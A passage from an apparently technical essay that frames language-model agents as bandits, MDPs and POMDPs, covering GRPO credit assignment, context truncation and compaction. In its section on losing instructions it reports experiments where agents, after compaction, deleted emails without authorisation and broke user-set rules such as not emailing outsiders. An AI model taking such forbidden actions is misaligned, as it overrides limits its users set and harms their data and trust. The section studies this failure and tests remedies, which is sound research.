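where π(*o*ᵢₜ) is the model's probability for the token, given the text before it. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model by raising the log-probability of the tokens in example responses. The first half of the expression does this with the model's own correct responses, and the second half does the reverse with its incorrect ones. Samineni and colleagues call this filtered iterative supervised fine-tuning: the model writes responses, a verifier sorts them, the model trains on the sorted responses, and the cycle repeats.

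The two methods weight responses slightly differently. When one response in five is correct, GRPO gives it four times the weight of each incorrect one, and when four in five are correct, the incorrect one gets four times the weight of each correct one. The filtered method always weights both kinds equally. The word "supervised" is also debatable. Policy-gradient methods have always sampled from the current model and lowered the probability of what failed, so one could equally call the filtered method a simple form of reinforcement learning. Under either name, the value of an intermediate state does not appear in the expression.

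The algebra also helps explain why responses grow longer during training, which DeepSeek took as a sign of deeper reasoning. Because GRPO divides by length, it penalizes each token of an incorrect response less when the response is longer. With an advantage of −0.5, the penalty per token is 0.005 for a 100-token response and 0.0005 for a 1,000-token one. When Samineni and colleagues trained a model on Countdown, a number puzzle, its incorrect responses became much longer while its correct ones changed little. Incorrect responses also lengthened under filtered fine-tuning on both kinds of response, but not under fine-tuning on correct responses alone. The problem is the division by length, which a method could drop while keeping the same states and actions.

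### The GSM8K and Countdown results

Samineni and colleagues compared the methods on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and on Countdown, where the model must combine three or four numbers to reach a target. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved by two sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model.

| Training | GSM8K, 0.5B | Countdown, 0.5B | GSM8K, 1.5B | Countdown, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
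| None | 0.07 | 0.05 | 22.67 | 0.09 |
| GRPO | 55.87 | 37.73 | 78.24 | 71.43 |
| Fine-tuning on correct responses | 51.71 | 44.01 | 74.98 | 53.57 |
| Fine-tuning on incorrect responses | 55.27 | 0.00 | 76.04 | 0.00 |
| Fine-tuning on both | 55.72 | 37.86 | 76.37 | 65.89 |

On GSM8K, fine-tuning on both kinds of response comes within 2 points of GRPO. The same is true with larger models, where it scores 83.7% to GRPO's 82.4% with DeepSeek-Math-7B and 91.5% to 92.1% with Qwen3-8B. But GSM8K does not separate the methods well, since even training on failures alone nearly matches GRPO there. Countdown separates them better, and GRPO leads there by 5.5 points with the 1.5B model. Chance in the choice of the 1,000 test problems would not easily explain a gap that large. Samineni and colleagues call the methods "comparable", which is fair for most of their results but overstates how close the methods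 are on Countdown with the 1.5B model.

He, Xia and colleagues (2025) prove in *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* that if a response's score is the sum of unknown rewards for its tokens, the score alone is enough for an unbiased estimate of the token-level policy gradient. This weakens the argument that spreading credit evenly over tokens reduces the problem to a bandit. Roughly, a helpful token appears more often in successful responses than in failed ones, while a comma appears equally often in both, so the comma's credit averages out over many samples. GRPO only approximates this, because it also divides by the standard deviation of the scores and the length of the response. Even so, spreading credit evenly makes learning noisy but doesn't prevent the model from learning which tokens matter.

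### Where tool outputs break the argument

None of these experiments used tools. When the coding agent runs the failing test, the environment adds an error message to the text. The state is therefore no longer a string of only the agent's own actions, and the agent cannot choose the whole log as a single action.

One could still describe the task as a bandit problem by treating a complete conditional plan, with an instruction for every possible output, as the single choice. If an agent takes five turns, with two possible commands and two possible outputs at each, there are 2⁵ = 32 fixed sequences of commands but 2³¹, or about 2.1 billion, conditional plans, because a plan must specify a command for each of 31 possible situations. Any decision problem with finitely many turns and options can be described this way, so the description is as uninformative as treating the whole history as the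 state.

Not every tool makes the task sequential. A maths problem with a calculator is still close to a bandit problem, because the calculator's output follows from the expression the model typed, and the model could have worked it out unaided with enough computation.

Agents can also learn from tool outputs, as well as from the reward. *TAPO* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) alternates ordinary reward training with training the model to predict the next observation from the current one and the action. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, this raised GRPO's success rate from 77.6% to 83.6% on ALFWorld and from 66.1% to 73.7% on WebShop, a simulated shopping site. Some of the gain might come from extra practice on the environment's text. But the method takes its training target from the transitions of an MDP, and a contextual bandit has no next observation to predict.

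The assumption about credit, by contrast, often still holds when models use tools. Golubev and colleagues gave every token in a coding run the same credit, and *TreeHCA* (2026) describes GRPO as doing the same for agents. Yang and colleagues report that nearly all methods for language models base credit on the outcome of the complete run rather than on estimates made during it. So the task can be sequential while the learning rule treats each run as a single choice.

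### Plans fixed in advance and plans that react

Suppose a fault is equally likely to be in either of two files, and the agent may make only one edit, which works only in the faulty file. An open-loop plan is fixed before the run starts, so the agent must choose the file in advance and succeeds 50% of the time. Adding a command to read the log doesn't help, because the plan contains the same edit whatever is in the log. In a closed-loop plan, the agent's actions can depend on what it observes during the run. If the log shows which file is faulty, the agent can read it, edit that file and succeed every time.

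The difference between the two plans can serve as a measure of how sequential a task is:

gap = success rate of the best closed-loop plan − success rate of the best open-loop plan

In the example, the gap is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. It can never be negative, because a closed-loop plan need not use the agent's observations. The gap is closely related to the value of information in decision theory. For a maths problem without tools, the gap is zero, however many tokens the answer takes, and Samineni and colleagues' bandit describes the task accurately.

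Small changes to a task can change the gap a lot. If the file named in the log is the right one only 80% of the time, the gap falls to 0.3. With ten candidate files and a reliable log, it rises to 0.9. If the agent may make two edits, and editing a working file does no harm, a fixed plan can edit both files and the gap disappears. It also disappears if the right file is already named in the issue text. A long task can have no gap, for example when an agent has to apply the same forty edits whatever the outputs are.

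The calculation has to cover all the situations the agent cannot tell apart at the start. For a single repository with repeatable tools, some fixed list of commands always repairs the fault, so the gap is zero. The gap reappears when the same prompt could come with either fault, because no single list using one edit repairs both.

Nobody can compute the best plan for a real repository, either with feedback or without it. A practical substitute is to run a model in the ordinary loop, run it again with instructions to write all its commands before it sees any output, and compare the success rates. This measures how much that model gains from feedback, which may differ from the gap between the two best plans. A model that ignores its test results would show no gain even on tasks where they are essential.

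Measuring the benefit of extra turns is a worse substitute, because a fixed plan can also do more with more commands. Wang and Ammanabrolu found that allowing 40 tool calls instead of 10, along with more text, raised a trained 8-billion-parameter model's score on software repairs from 3% to 22%.

### Credit for individual turns

Evenly spread credit can teach an agent to react to what it reads. Suppose the agent with two candidate files reads and follows the log in half its runs and guesses in the other half. It succeeds 75% of the time. If we leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, a run's credit is its reward minus 0.75. Runs that use the log always get +0.25. Runs that guess get +0.25 if the guess is right and −0.75 if it is wrong, an average of −0.25. Training therefore favours reading the log, but a lucky guess gets as much credit as an informed edit.

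Turn-level credit removes this noise. It usually requires a critic, a model that estimates the chance of success from each point in a run. Here an accurate critic would estimate 75% at the start, 100% once the agent has read the log, and 50% once it has decided to guess. Reading the log therefore gets a credit of +0.25, and deciding to guess gets −0.25. The choice of file in a guess gets no credit, because each file was equally likely to be the right one.

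Pernot and Retault turn this difference into a general prediction. They call a turn routine if every possible action leaves the same odds of each final reward, and critical otherwise. The guess is therefore a routine turn. The decision density ρ is the average fraction of turns that are critical. Routine turns add no useful signal to training, but they do add noise when credit is assigned to whole runs rather than perfectly to each turn. If the number of critical turns stays fixed while routine ones accumulate, the turn-level method's advantage in signal-to-noise ratio grows in proportion to ρ^(−1/2). For example, if a task of 4 critical turns grows to 40 turns, of which the same 4 are critical, the advantage rises by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. The whole-run method would need about ten times as many runs to make up for that increase.

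Pernot and Retault tested the prediction in an artificial environment called *Diluted Doors*, where they could set ρ exactly. The formula accounted for 99.9% of the variation in the measured ratio over a fifty-fold range of ρ. An MDP with a stated reward therefore gave a numerical prediction that the data could have contradicted. But they built the environment to satisfy the theory's assumptions, so we can infer little about real agents from the result. Routine turns are also hard to recognise in practice. One of their examples is the choice between running the full test suite and running only the failing test, but in the repair of parse(), that choice determines whether the agent finds out about the three functions it broke.

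A critic for a large language model takes a lot of compute, so several groups have looked for ways to assign credit to individual turns without one. *RTPO* (2026) explains why comparing the fifth turn of one run with the fifth turn of another doesn't work. By then the two runs have often reached different situations, so a difference in outcome may come from the situation rather than the action.

GiGPO, the method introduced in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025), compares only actions that agents took in the same environment state, such as a particular page of search results. It runs the agent several times on one task and groups the actions taken each time a given state appeared. For each action, it calculates the discounted reward that followed, compares that reward with the group's average, and adds the result to the ordinary whole-run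 advantage.

In an example from WebShop, one agent opens the wrong item, goes back to the results and opens the right one. Another goes to the next page of results and never finds the item. GiGPO ranks opening the right item first, opening the wrong item second and going to the next page last. Opening the wrong item gets some credit because that run eventually succeeded, but less than opening the right one because success came later. Whole-run credit would give both clicks in the successful run the same credit.

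The charge that the description is empty does not account for GiGPO's dependence on how the state is defined. If Feng and colleagues had defined the state as the whole history, nearly every group after the opening turns would contain a single action, the comparison would give zero, and little more than GRPO would remain. They report gains over GRPO of more than 12 points on ALFWorld and 9 on WebShop, so the choice of state makes a measurable difference.

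The table below gives success rates for different ways of assigning credit. The ALFWorld and WebShop figures, for GRPO and GiGPO, come from Li and colleagues. Their GiGPO results for the 7B model match those of Feng and colleagues down to the error bars, so they are probably copied rather than independently replicated. The other rows come from *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Ren, Yang and colleagues, 2026) and cover agents that answer questions by searching. BrowseComp-Plus contains questions that take many searches, GAIA tests general assistants, and HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) contains expert-level academic questions.

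| Task | Model | Whole run (GRPO) | State or turn | Turn and token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 72.8 | 86.7 | |
| ALFWorld | Qwen2.5-7B | 77.6 | 90.8 | |
| WebShop | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 56.8 | 67.4 | |
| WebShop | Qwen2.5-7B | 66.1 | 75.2 | |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Qwen3-4B | 39.3 | 41.8 | 48.1 |
| GAIA | Qwen3-4B | 33.9 | 34.2 | 39.5 |
| HLE | Qwen3-4B | 8.5 | 7.9 | 9.9 |

GiGPO's gains may not carry over to coding. It identifies a state by what the agent observes, and the coding agent sees "The test passes" after both the harmful edit and the good one. If GiGPO grouped those two occasions, it would compare actions from different repositories as if they came from the same one. *TreeHCA* adds that comparable alternatives may be scarce at the points in a run that matter most. Feng and colleagues themselves attribute many repeated states to loops and ineffective actions, so a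 more capable agent might produce fewer repeated states for the method to compare.

On the search tasks, turn-level credit alone makes little difference. It scores 2.5 points higher than GRPO on BrowseComp-Plus, 0.3 higher on GAIA and 0.6 lower on HLE. Ren and colleagues' full method gains more by also adjusting the credit of individual tokens within each turn, while keeping the average token credit equal to the turn's credit. These results come from the best checkpoint of a single training run per setting. The turn-level version also differs from GRPO in using a critic and in how it corrects for changes in the model during training, so differences of a point or two may be unrelated to credit.

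Token-level credit can be hard to interpret even when it helps. *VETTA* (2026) describes a successful ALFWorld run in which an agent goes to a desk, picks up a book and uses a lamp. The three turns receive credits of 1.49, 2.35 and 1.88. Within the command to pick up the book, the method adds 0.18 for the word "take" and subtracts 0.70 for "from", though nothing in the task suggests that "from" was a mistake.

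Estimates from Ren and colleagues' critic give some support for treating a turn as the natural unit. The critic estimated a search agent's chance of success in 2,048 runs, which averaged about eight turns each. In the median run, 89.5% of the variation in these estimates lay between turns, rather than within a turn as the model wrote. This fits the idea that tool outputs provide new information, although a learned critic can be wrong.

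Another comparison is with PPO, an older method that uses a critic to give each token its own credit. On GSM8K, where no tool output interrupts the response, Samineni and colleagues found PPO and GRPO within 0.5 points of each other for both of the larger models they tested. On Automation Bench, a set of automation tasks scored by checks on the final result, Ren and colleagues found that PPO scored 11.7% to GRPO's 4.3% with a 4-billion-parameter model, and 14.2% to 5.0% with a 30-billion-parameter one. This would be expected if finer credit matters more when tools are involved. But with the smaller model, PPO led by only 1.5 points on BrowseComp-Plus and trailed by 2.2 on GAIA, so tool use alone does not ensure that finer credit helps much. The open-loop gap or the decision density might explain the difference between these tasks, but neither group measured them.

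## The context window as partial observability

A plan that reacts to observations is better than a fixed one only if the agent can still use an observation when it matters. For a language-model agent, this depends on the context window, the limited amount of text the model can read when producing its next output. When the text of a run no longer fits in the window, the harness has to leave something out. Whether this counts as partial observability, and so is a reason to model the agent as a POMDP, depends on why the agent lacks the information.

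### Hidden facts, dropped text and unused text

Suppose the coding agent submits its repair of parse() without fixing the three functions that its edit broke. If it never ran the full test suite, nothing it has read reveals the damage, which is then a *hidden fact*. If it ran the suite on turn 5 and received the failures, but the harness had deleted that output by turn 30 to make room, the failures are *dropped text*. If the failures are still in the window, 60,000 tokens back, but the model writes its next command as if the tests had passed, they are *unused text*.

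All these runs end with the same bad patch, but they need different fixes. If the agent never saw a fact it needed, it has to run another command. If the text was dropped from the context window, the agent needs a better memory. If the text was still there but the model didn't use it, the fix is a better model or a shorter prompt.

When an agent misses damage, we can tell whether the problem or the policy is at fault by holding the commands and outputs fixed and asking whether a different policy could have known about it. If the agent never ran the test suite, no policy could have known, so the limitation is part of the problem. If the test output was dropped from the context, a policy that read the full history would still have had it. If the output was in the context but the model didn't use it, a better-trained model would have. The last two failures are therefore limitations of the policy.

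Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2020) take the usual view in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, treating memory as a remedy for partial observability. They give the example of an agent with a first-person view, which cannot see behind itself but can remember what it saw there a few steps ago. An agent with a poor memory therefore faces the same problem as one with a good memory, but handles it worse.

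Hsu, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Organize then Retrieve*, give a practical way to tell whether an agent lost information or had it and didn't use it. They run the agent on the same tasks twice, once with its raw history and once with an organised memory from which another model retrieves what seems relevant. If the agent succeeds only with the raw history, the memory probably lost something it needed. If it succeeds only with the organised memory, it probably had the information in its raw history and failed to use it. A single pair of runs can also differ by luck, and if the agent fails both times, the task may involve a hidden fact or may be too hard.

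### The truncation rule

Kausik, Swaminathan and Kallus (2026), in *The Context Gathering Decision Process*, study agents that search a large hidden body of text, such as a codebase, through tool calls. They write the usual harness as a rule for updating what the model reads:

next context = Truncate(context + action + observation)

next action = LLM(next context)

Truncate leaves the text unchanged until the context window is full, then drops the oldest steps. Kausik and colleagues treat the context as the agent's implicit belief state, and in later experiments they replace it with an explicit written belief state.

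Truncating the context does not change the codebase or what a command prints, so the POMDP and the best reward any policy could earn are the same as they would be with an unlimited window. The context can always be computed from the history, so the harness and the model together form a policy on the history, restricted to what survives truncation. This is a finite-memory policy, meaning one that can use only a bounded summary or a recent stretch of the history, and the restriction lowers the reward this agent can reach.

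A limited window therefore doesn't make a task a POMDP. A sliding-tile puzzle that the harness prints in full on every turn is fully observable, even if the model can read only 500 tokens. Even with an unlimited window, an agent would not know about the three broken functions until it ran their tests.

Truncation becomes partial observability if the harness counts as part of the environment, as it does for Luo and colleagues, because the dropped text is then part of the state that the prompt leaves out. Hsu and colleagues come close to this by adding external memory to their decision process as a separate component with its own transition rule. Anyone who draws the boundary this way should say so, because the boundary determines whether a deleted test output counts as hidden state in the environment or as a failure of the agent's memory.

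*The Agent That Doesn't Know Itself* (Waites, 2026) gives an example of partial observability where the environment includes the harness. Many harnesses use compaction, which replaces a long history with a shorter summary so that the agent can continue. Waites notes that specialised code outside the agent normally does this. When he triggered a compaction and asked the model whether one had happened, it said no and explained the summary in its context as a briefing from the start of the conversation. Once he added a line to the prompt giving the number of compactions so far, the model answered correctly. This is one informal demonstration, but it shows that the harness can have a variable, here the compaction count, that the model lacks unless it is added to the prompt.

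Harnesses usually keep the full log in storage, so they could in principle write a fresh summary of all of it before every call. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) estimates that, for a coding session with 800,000 tokens of history, one 100,000-token summary would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes at the prices and speed of Claude Fable 5. Deployed agents therefore carry the old summary forward and later summarise it again. A harness could also give the model a tool for searching the stored log. The agent could then look up dropped text, provided that something in its context gave it a reason to look.

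### The tiger problem with a short window

In a standard teaching example for POMDPs, the reward lost to truncation can be calculated exactly. A tiger is behind one of two doors, each equally likely. Listening gives a reward of −1 and a report of "left" or "right" that is correct 85% of the time. Opening the safe door gives 10, opening the tiger's door gives −100, and walking away gives 0. The episode ends when the agent opens a door or walks away.

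After one report, the agent should believe with 85% confidence that the tiger is where the report places it. Opening the other door is then worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. After two reports that agree, the belief is 0.85² ÷ (0.85² + 0.15²), or 97.0%, and opening is worth about +6.7. Reports that disagree cancel out, so only the lead of one answer over the other matters:

| Lead in reports | Belief about the tiger | Value of opening the other door |
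|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | −45 |
| 1 | 85% | −6.5 |
| 2 | 97.0% | +6.7 |
| 3 | 99.5% | +9.4 |

The best policy is to listen until the lead reaches three and then open. This takes 4.2 reports on average and earns about +5.2 after subtracting the penalty for listening. Opening at a lead of two earns about +4.0.

If the harness keeps only the latest report, the text in the window never supports a belief above 85%, so opening looks just as bad after the hundredth report as after the first. No rule based only on the latest report does better than walking away without listening, for a total of 0.

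Even adding a turn number to the prompt would change this. The agent could walk away if the first report is "right", listen again if it is "left", and open the right-hand door only if the second report is also "left". The agent reaches the second report only if the first was "left", so it opens the door only after two matching reports, even though it reads one at a time. This rule earns about +1.0. Whether a window is too short therefore depends on everything the harness puts in it, including details that nobody thought of as memory.

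An agent whose window holds only two reports can be overconfident. After "left", "right", "right", it sees two reports that agree, which on their own would justify a belief of 97.0%. In the full record "right" leads by only one, so the correct belief is 85% and opening loses 6.5 on average. An agent that listens until its last two reports agree earns about +2.3, but it would earn about +3.0 by walking away if the first two disagree.

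The agent can reach the same belief it would from the full history by storing only a running count, the number of "left" reports minus the number of "right" reports. It adds or subtracts 1 each time it listens. It doesn't need the old reports, because any two histories with the same count give the same belief. The count is therefore a sufficient statistic, like the belief state. After a hundred reports, the count fits into 8 bits, while the log takes 100 bits.

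The count is sufficient only because every report is equally reliable and the tiger stays put. If the agent later learns that its third report came from a faulty microphone, it needs to know what that report was to correct the count. Tirmazi and colleagues build their theory of compaction on this difficulty, which is that the harness fixes the summary before the agent's later needs are known. They compare compaction to one-way communication, in which one party sees the data and sends a single message, and another must answer a question from that message alone. They prove that the smallest summary sufficient to answer a given set of questions at a given error rate is as long as the shortest such message.

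They also distinguish selecting pieces of the history from writing a new text about it. In the tiger problem, keeping some of the reports is selection, and keeping the running count is writing. For one family of questions, they show that selection needs more space than writing by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of items.

In one case study, Anthropic's compaction service received 15,000 items and was told that the only later questions would be whether particular items were on the list. After compaction, the error rate was close to that of random guessing. A Bloom filter, a standard data structure for such questions, did far better in the same space, and a control experiment traced the errors to compaction. Few agents need to remember 15,000 arbitrary items, so the result measures how far the service is from optimal, not how often it fails in ordinary work.

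### When a short memory is enough

A memoryless policy uses only the latest observation. *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) notes that such policies can be arbitrarily worse than the best policy, and cites Littman's 1994 proof that finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard, which makes an efficient general method unlikely. These are worst-case results, and *Learning Policies with External Memory* reports that memoryless policies do fairly well in many partially observable problems.

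A memoryless agent can also do better by acting at random. Suppose two dead ends look identical, but the way out is to the left in one and to the right in the other, and a wrong turn brings the agent back to the same view. An agent that always turns the same way will be stuck forever in one of the two, while an agent that tosses a coin gets out of either in two attempts on average. Language models usually sample their outputs, so an agent with a very short window may get some of this benefit by accident.

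Golowich and colleagues ask when a short window is nearly as good as the full history. Their condition, called observability, is that agents with different beliefs must expect noticeably different observations. For any two beliefs *b* and *b′*,

‖*O*ᵀ*b* − *O*ᵀ*b′*‖₁ ≥ γ ‖*b* − *b′*‖₁

Here *O*ᵀ*b* lists the probability of each possible observation under belief *b*, ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences, and γ is a positive number unrelated to the discount factor. In the tiger problem, γ is 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7.

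Under this condition, an agent can forget everything, treat all *S* states as equally likely, and start updating again. After *t* steps, its belief's average distance from the correct one is at most (1 − γ⁴)^*t* × *S*, so the effect of forgetting shrinks exponentially. For the tiger problem, this guarantees a distance below 0.1 after 11 reports. With γ = 0.5, the same guarantee takes 143 steps for a thousand states and 250 for a million. The bound is conservative, but the number of steps it requires grows slowly with the number of states, and it holds however actions change the state.

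*Learning in Observable POMDPs, without Computationally Intractable Oracles* (2022) uses the same result to learn good behaviour when no model of the environment is given. *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (2026) replaces observability with a broader condition that is easier to check. It also gives an upper bound on memory. If the horizon and the numbers of states, actions and observations are all at most *K*, its algorithm retains on the order of (log *K*)² bits. For a *K* of one million, (log₂ *K*)² is about 400. Whether any method could use fewer bits is an open question.

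Coding agents do not meet the observability condition. When the agent reruns the date test, it gets the same output whether or not it has broken three other functions, so γ is 0 for those two states. The condition also requires at least as many possible observations as states, and a short printout has far fewer possible values than a repository. Even if each pair of states looked different, planning could still be intractable, as Golowich and colleagues prove.

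The mathematics still suggests what a harness can safely drop. Forgetting an observation does little harm when later ones would reveal the same information. For example, an agent that has lost the contents of a file can reopen it. But suppose a user writes at the start of a session that the agent must not delete any email without approval. The instruction is part of the state because it affects which actions count as success, but no listing of the inbox will show it. Once it leaves the context window, the agent loses it unless something carries it forward. This argument goes beyond what Golowich and colleagues discuss, but it gives a prediction to compare with experiments. Agents should perform only slightly worse when a harness deletes old tool outputs, and much worse when it deletes instructions.

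### Learning what to remember

Another line of theory avoids using beliefs, because nobody can write down the model that a correct belief update needs. *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (Sinha and Mahajan, 2024) reviews methods in which the agent instead maintains an "agent state", which can be any summary that the agent can update from the summary's previous value and the latest step.

Kar, Chandak and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning*, write this as two random rules:

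*S*ₜ ~ ν(· | *S*ₜ₋₁, *A*ₜ₋₁, *O*ₜ)

*A*ₜ ~ φ(· | *S*ₜ)

Here *S* is the agent state, a summary of the history, and not the state of the world. The rule ν updates *S* after each action *A* and observation *O*, and φ chooses the next action from *S*. The running count in the tiger problem fits this form, and so does an agent with compaction, where ν appends text and occasionally rewrites it. If *S* has room for the complete history, ν need not discard any of it.

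Earlier methods usually trained the summary to predict future observations. Kar and colleagues instead train both rules together to increase reward, because a summary that predicts everything may have to be large, and much of what it predicts may not matter. Their method compared favourably with two prediction-based methods of similar size in five test environments. They prove, for a finite set of summaries, that training settles at a point where small changes no longer help, though this may not be the best policy. They mention a chatbot as an example but did not train a language model.

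This theory describes deployed agents more accurately than the others discussed here, and it identifies a step that most of those agents skip. Tirmazi and colleagues report that production harnesses typically prompt a language model to write the summary, and that their designers rely largely on trial and error. In the notation above, developers train φ extensively but specify ν with a prompt.

### Deleting old tool outputs

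In *The Complexity Trap*, Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of shortening a coding agent's history. Tool outputs made up about 84% of the tokens in an average turn. With masking, the harness replaces every output older than ten turns with a short placeholder but keeps all the model's reasoning and commands. With summarising, a language model condenses 21 old turns at a time and leaves the last ten intact. They ran both on SWE-bench Verified, with up to 250 turns per task, and compared them with an agent that kept its full history. Each table cell gives the percentage of tasks solved and the average cost of a run.

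| Model | Full history | Old outputs masked | Old turns summarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0%, $1.12 | 15.0%, $0.55 | 16.0%, $0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 23.0%, $0.51 | 24.6%, $0.46 | 24.8%, $0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4%, $1.29 | 54.8%, $0.61 | 53.8%, $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8%, $0.41 | 35.6%, $0.18 | 36.0%, $0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 40.4%, $0.56 | 36.4%, $0.24 | 31.4%, $0.25 |

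In the first four rows, neither method changed the success rate by more than chance could explain, and each cut the cost by about half in most cases. This fits the prediction about old tool outputs. The agent can rerun a command whose output it has lost, it has often recorded what the output showed in its reasoning, and many old outputs are out of date because the agent has since edited the file.

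The last row is an exception. Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking enabled lost 4 points from masking and 9 from summarising, both statistically significant drops. This may be because it made better use of its old outputs than the other models did. If so, models newer than the 2025 ones used in all five setups may lose more from masking than most of this table suggests.

Extra history can never reduce the expected reward of a perfect POMDP solver, because the solver can ignore it. Real agents, however, can do worse with more text. Tirmazi and colleagues use the common name "context rot" for the decline in a model's reasoning as its input grows, and they define the effective context window as the length at which the decline becomes unacceptable. One cause researchers have documented is that models tend to overlook facts in the middle of a long text.

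More recently, Hsu and colleagues tested a retrieval method on LongMemEval, a set of questions about long conversations. Their method used between 1% and 16% of the tokens that other methods needed and scored higher than all of them, including those with no limit on context. The unlimited methods had all the text available, so their lower scores suggest that they didn't use some of it. Part of the difference may instead come from training, because Hsu and colleagues rewarded their retrieval model for finding the passages that contained the evidence.

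The POMDP formalism does not explain context rot, because it describes what information a policy receives, and in context rot the policy receives the information but uses it badly. The formalism does help diagnose the problem, since an agent that improves when part of its history is deleted cannot have been using that history optimally. But this follows from the general principle that extra information does not harm a rational decision-maker, which does not depend on hidden states or observation functions.

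### Losing instructions

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested an instruction much like the one about emails. They asked an agent to review an inbox and suggest deletions, but not to act until told. When the context passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it, and a scripted message then prompted the agent to continue but did not authorise any deletions. The agent deleted no emails before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but did so afterwards in 30 of them.

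The agent deleted emails in 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary had kept the instruction, and in 28 of the 75 where it had not. Dropped text therefore accounted for most of the agent's failures, but not all of them. When the researchers restated the instruction in the first message after compaction, which put it among the most recent text in the window, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions.

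The prompt to continue arrived only after compaction, so it may explain some of the difference between before and after. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) avoids this problem by sending the same forbidden request with the full history and with the compacted one. The tests covered seven models and nine rules, such as a ban on emailing people outside the company. No model broke a rule with the full history, but after compaction models did so in 30% of runs. The rate was 0% when the rule survived in the summary and 38% when it did not.

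Two further experiments separate the effect of dropped text from other explanations. In the first, GLM-5.1's violation rate was zero with an uncompressed context of 5,900 tokens, 60% with a summary that omitted the rule, and zero again when Chen restored the rule to that summary. In the second, one model acted on a summary written by another. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of runs with its own summaries and 53% with summaries by DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The DeepSeek model broke them in 93% of runs with its own summaries and 13% with GLM's. In the notation of Kar and colleagues, the failure was mostly in ν, not φ. However, 5,900 tokens is a short context, so these experiments provide little evidence about whether models overlook rules in very long ones. Chen also found that violations rose from 7% to 28% as the word limit for summaries fell from 300 to 15.

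The length of the history also affects the summariser. On one set of agent logs, Wang and colleagues found that about 90% of added instructions survived when the history was 10,000 tokens long. Survival fell as the history grew to 100,000 tokens, while the summaries stayed about the same length. This decline is expected from the comparison with one-way communication, because a message of fixed length has to cover more material. Across their main tests, only 17% of the instructions survived on average.

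Some instructions survive because the agent repeats them. When Wang and colleagues added an instruction to the start of a log and kept only the last five turns, it almost never survived. Instructions that were already in real software issues survived 17.5% of the time, because the coding agents had sometimes restated them while working. Repeating an instruction has the same effect as carrying the count forward in the tiger problem.

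Overall, the results fit the prediction that losing instructions does more damage than losing tool outputs, but the experiments used different tasks and models, and nobody seems to have deleted equal amounts of instructions and tool outputs from the same runs. The POMDP view did not predict which instructions would matter most. Chen found that compaction raised violations by 50 points for arbitrary company rules, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 for general safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Models have learned the general norms in training, so they follow them even after they are removed from the context. A POMDP can accommodate this by treating the norm as part of the policy, but only after someone knows which norms the model has already learned.

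The most effective remedy is to store instructions separately and add them back after every compaction. Chen's version brought violations back to 0% using about 47 tokens. A similar method by Wang and colleagues preserved over 90% of instructions, whereas fewer than 40% survived on their hardest set of conversations when they only asked the summariser to keep them. Waites recommends the same remedy for important documents. A POMDP theorist could have derived it from the fact that the environment never repeats an instruction, but these researchers found it by observing agents' failures.

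Separate storage works for instructions because it is clear in advance that they will matter. It is harder to predict whether the agent will need a particular line from one of forty files it has opened. If the summary omits a line the agent needs, the agent can reopen the file, but only if it recognises that the file's full contents are no longer in its context.

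## Whether agents act on the beliefs they hold

An agent can have a fact in its context window, state it correctly when asked, and still act as if it were false. In the POMDP account, a good agent estimates the hidden state from its history and then takes the action with the highest expected value under that estimate. Such an agent chooses badly only if its estimate is wrong or it values the wrong outcomes, so it cannot fail by ignoring what it correctly believes.

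A network that maps histories directly to actions could behave exactly like one with separate internal stages. But to find out whether an agent behaves this way, researchers have to compare its actions with its beliefs, which they measure in at least three ways.

### Three senses of belief

Consider the coding agent after its fourth turn, when the evidence supports a 40% chance that its edit to parse() has broken something else.

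A *decodable* belief is one that a researcher can read from the model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. Researchers usually do this with a probe, a small classifier trained on cases where they know the answer. If a probe can detect from the activations that an edit has broken something, the information is present in the network, but it may still have no effect on the agent's next command.

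A *reported* belief is the model's answer to a question, such as "What is the chance that your edit broke another function?" To ask it, the researcher must run the model again on different text, and the question may lead the model to work out something it had not worked out when it acted.

An agent's *implied* belief is the one that would make its action sensible. Suppose that working code earns a reward of 1 and broken code earns 0, that running the full test suite reduces the reward by 0.05, and that the agent can fix anything the suite finds. If *p* is the chance that the code is broken, the expected reward is 1 − *p* for submitting without running the suite and 0.95 for running it first, so skipping the suite makes sense only if *p* is below 5%. This threshold depends on the assumed reduction in reward. An agent that believed the chance was 40% would also skip the suite if it treated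 the reduction as 0.5.

A POMDP contains only one belief, so these measurements should agree in an agent that solves it. If the coding agent reports 40% and then submits, either it penalizes extra turns heavily or its report did not guide its action.

### Splitting regret in two

Suppose the agent may edit only one file, and a correct repair is worth 1. The agent believes with probability 0.7 that file A is faulty and with probability 0.3 that file B is, but it edits B.

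If it had known which file was faulty, it would have earned 1. By editing B it can expect only 0.3, so its expected regret is 0.7. This loss has two parts:

- The *belief-action gap* is the value of the best action under the agent's belief minus the value of the action it took: 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.
- The *value of perfect information* is what the agent would expect if it could learn the state before choosing, minus the value of the best action under its present belief: 1 − 0.7 = 0.3.

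The agent could have avoided the first loss by choosing A, without new evidence. To avoid the second, it would have needed new evidence, such as a log entry with the faulty file's name. An agent that edits A has made no mistake and has a gap of zero, but its expected regret is still 0.3.

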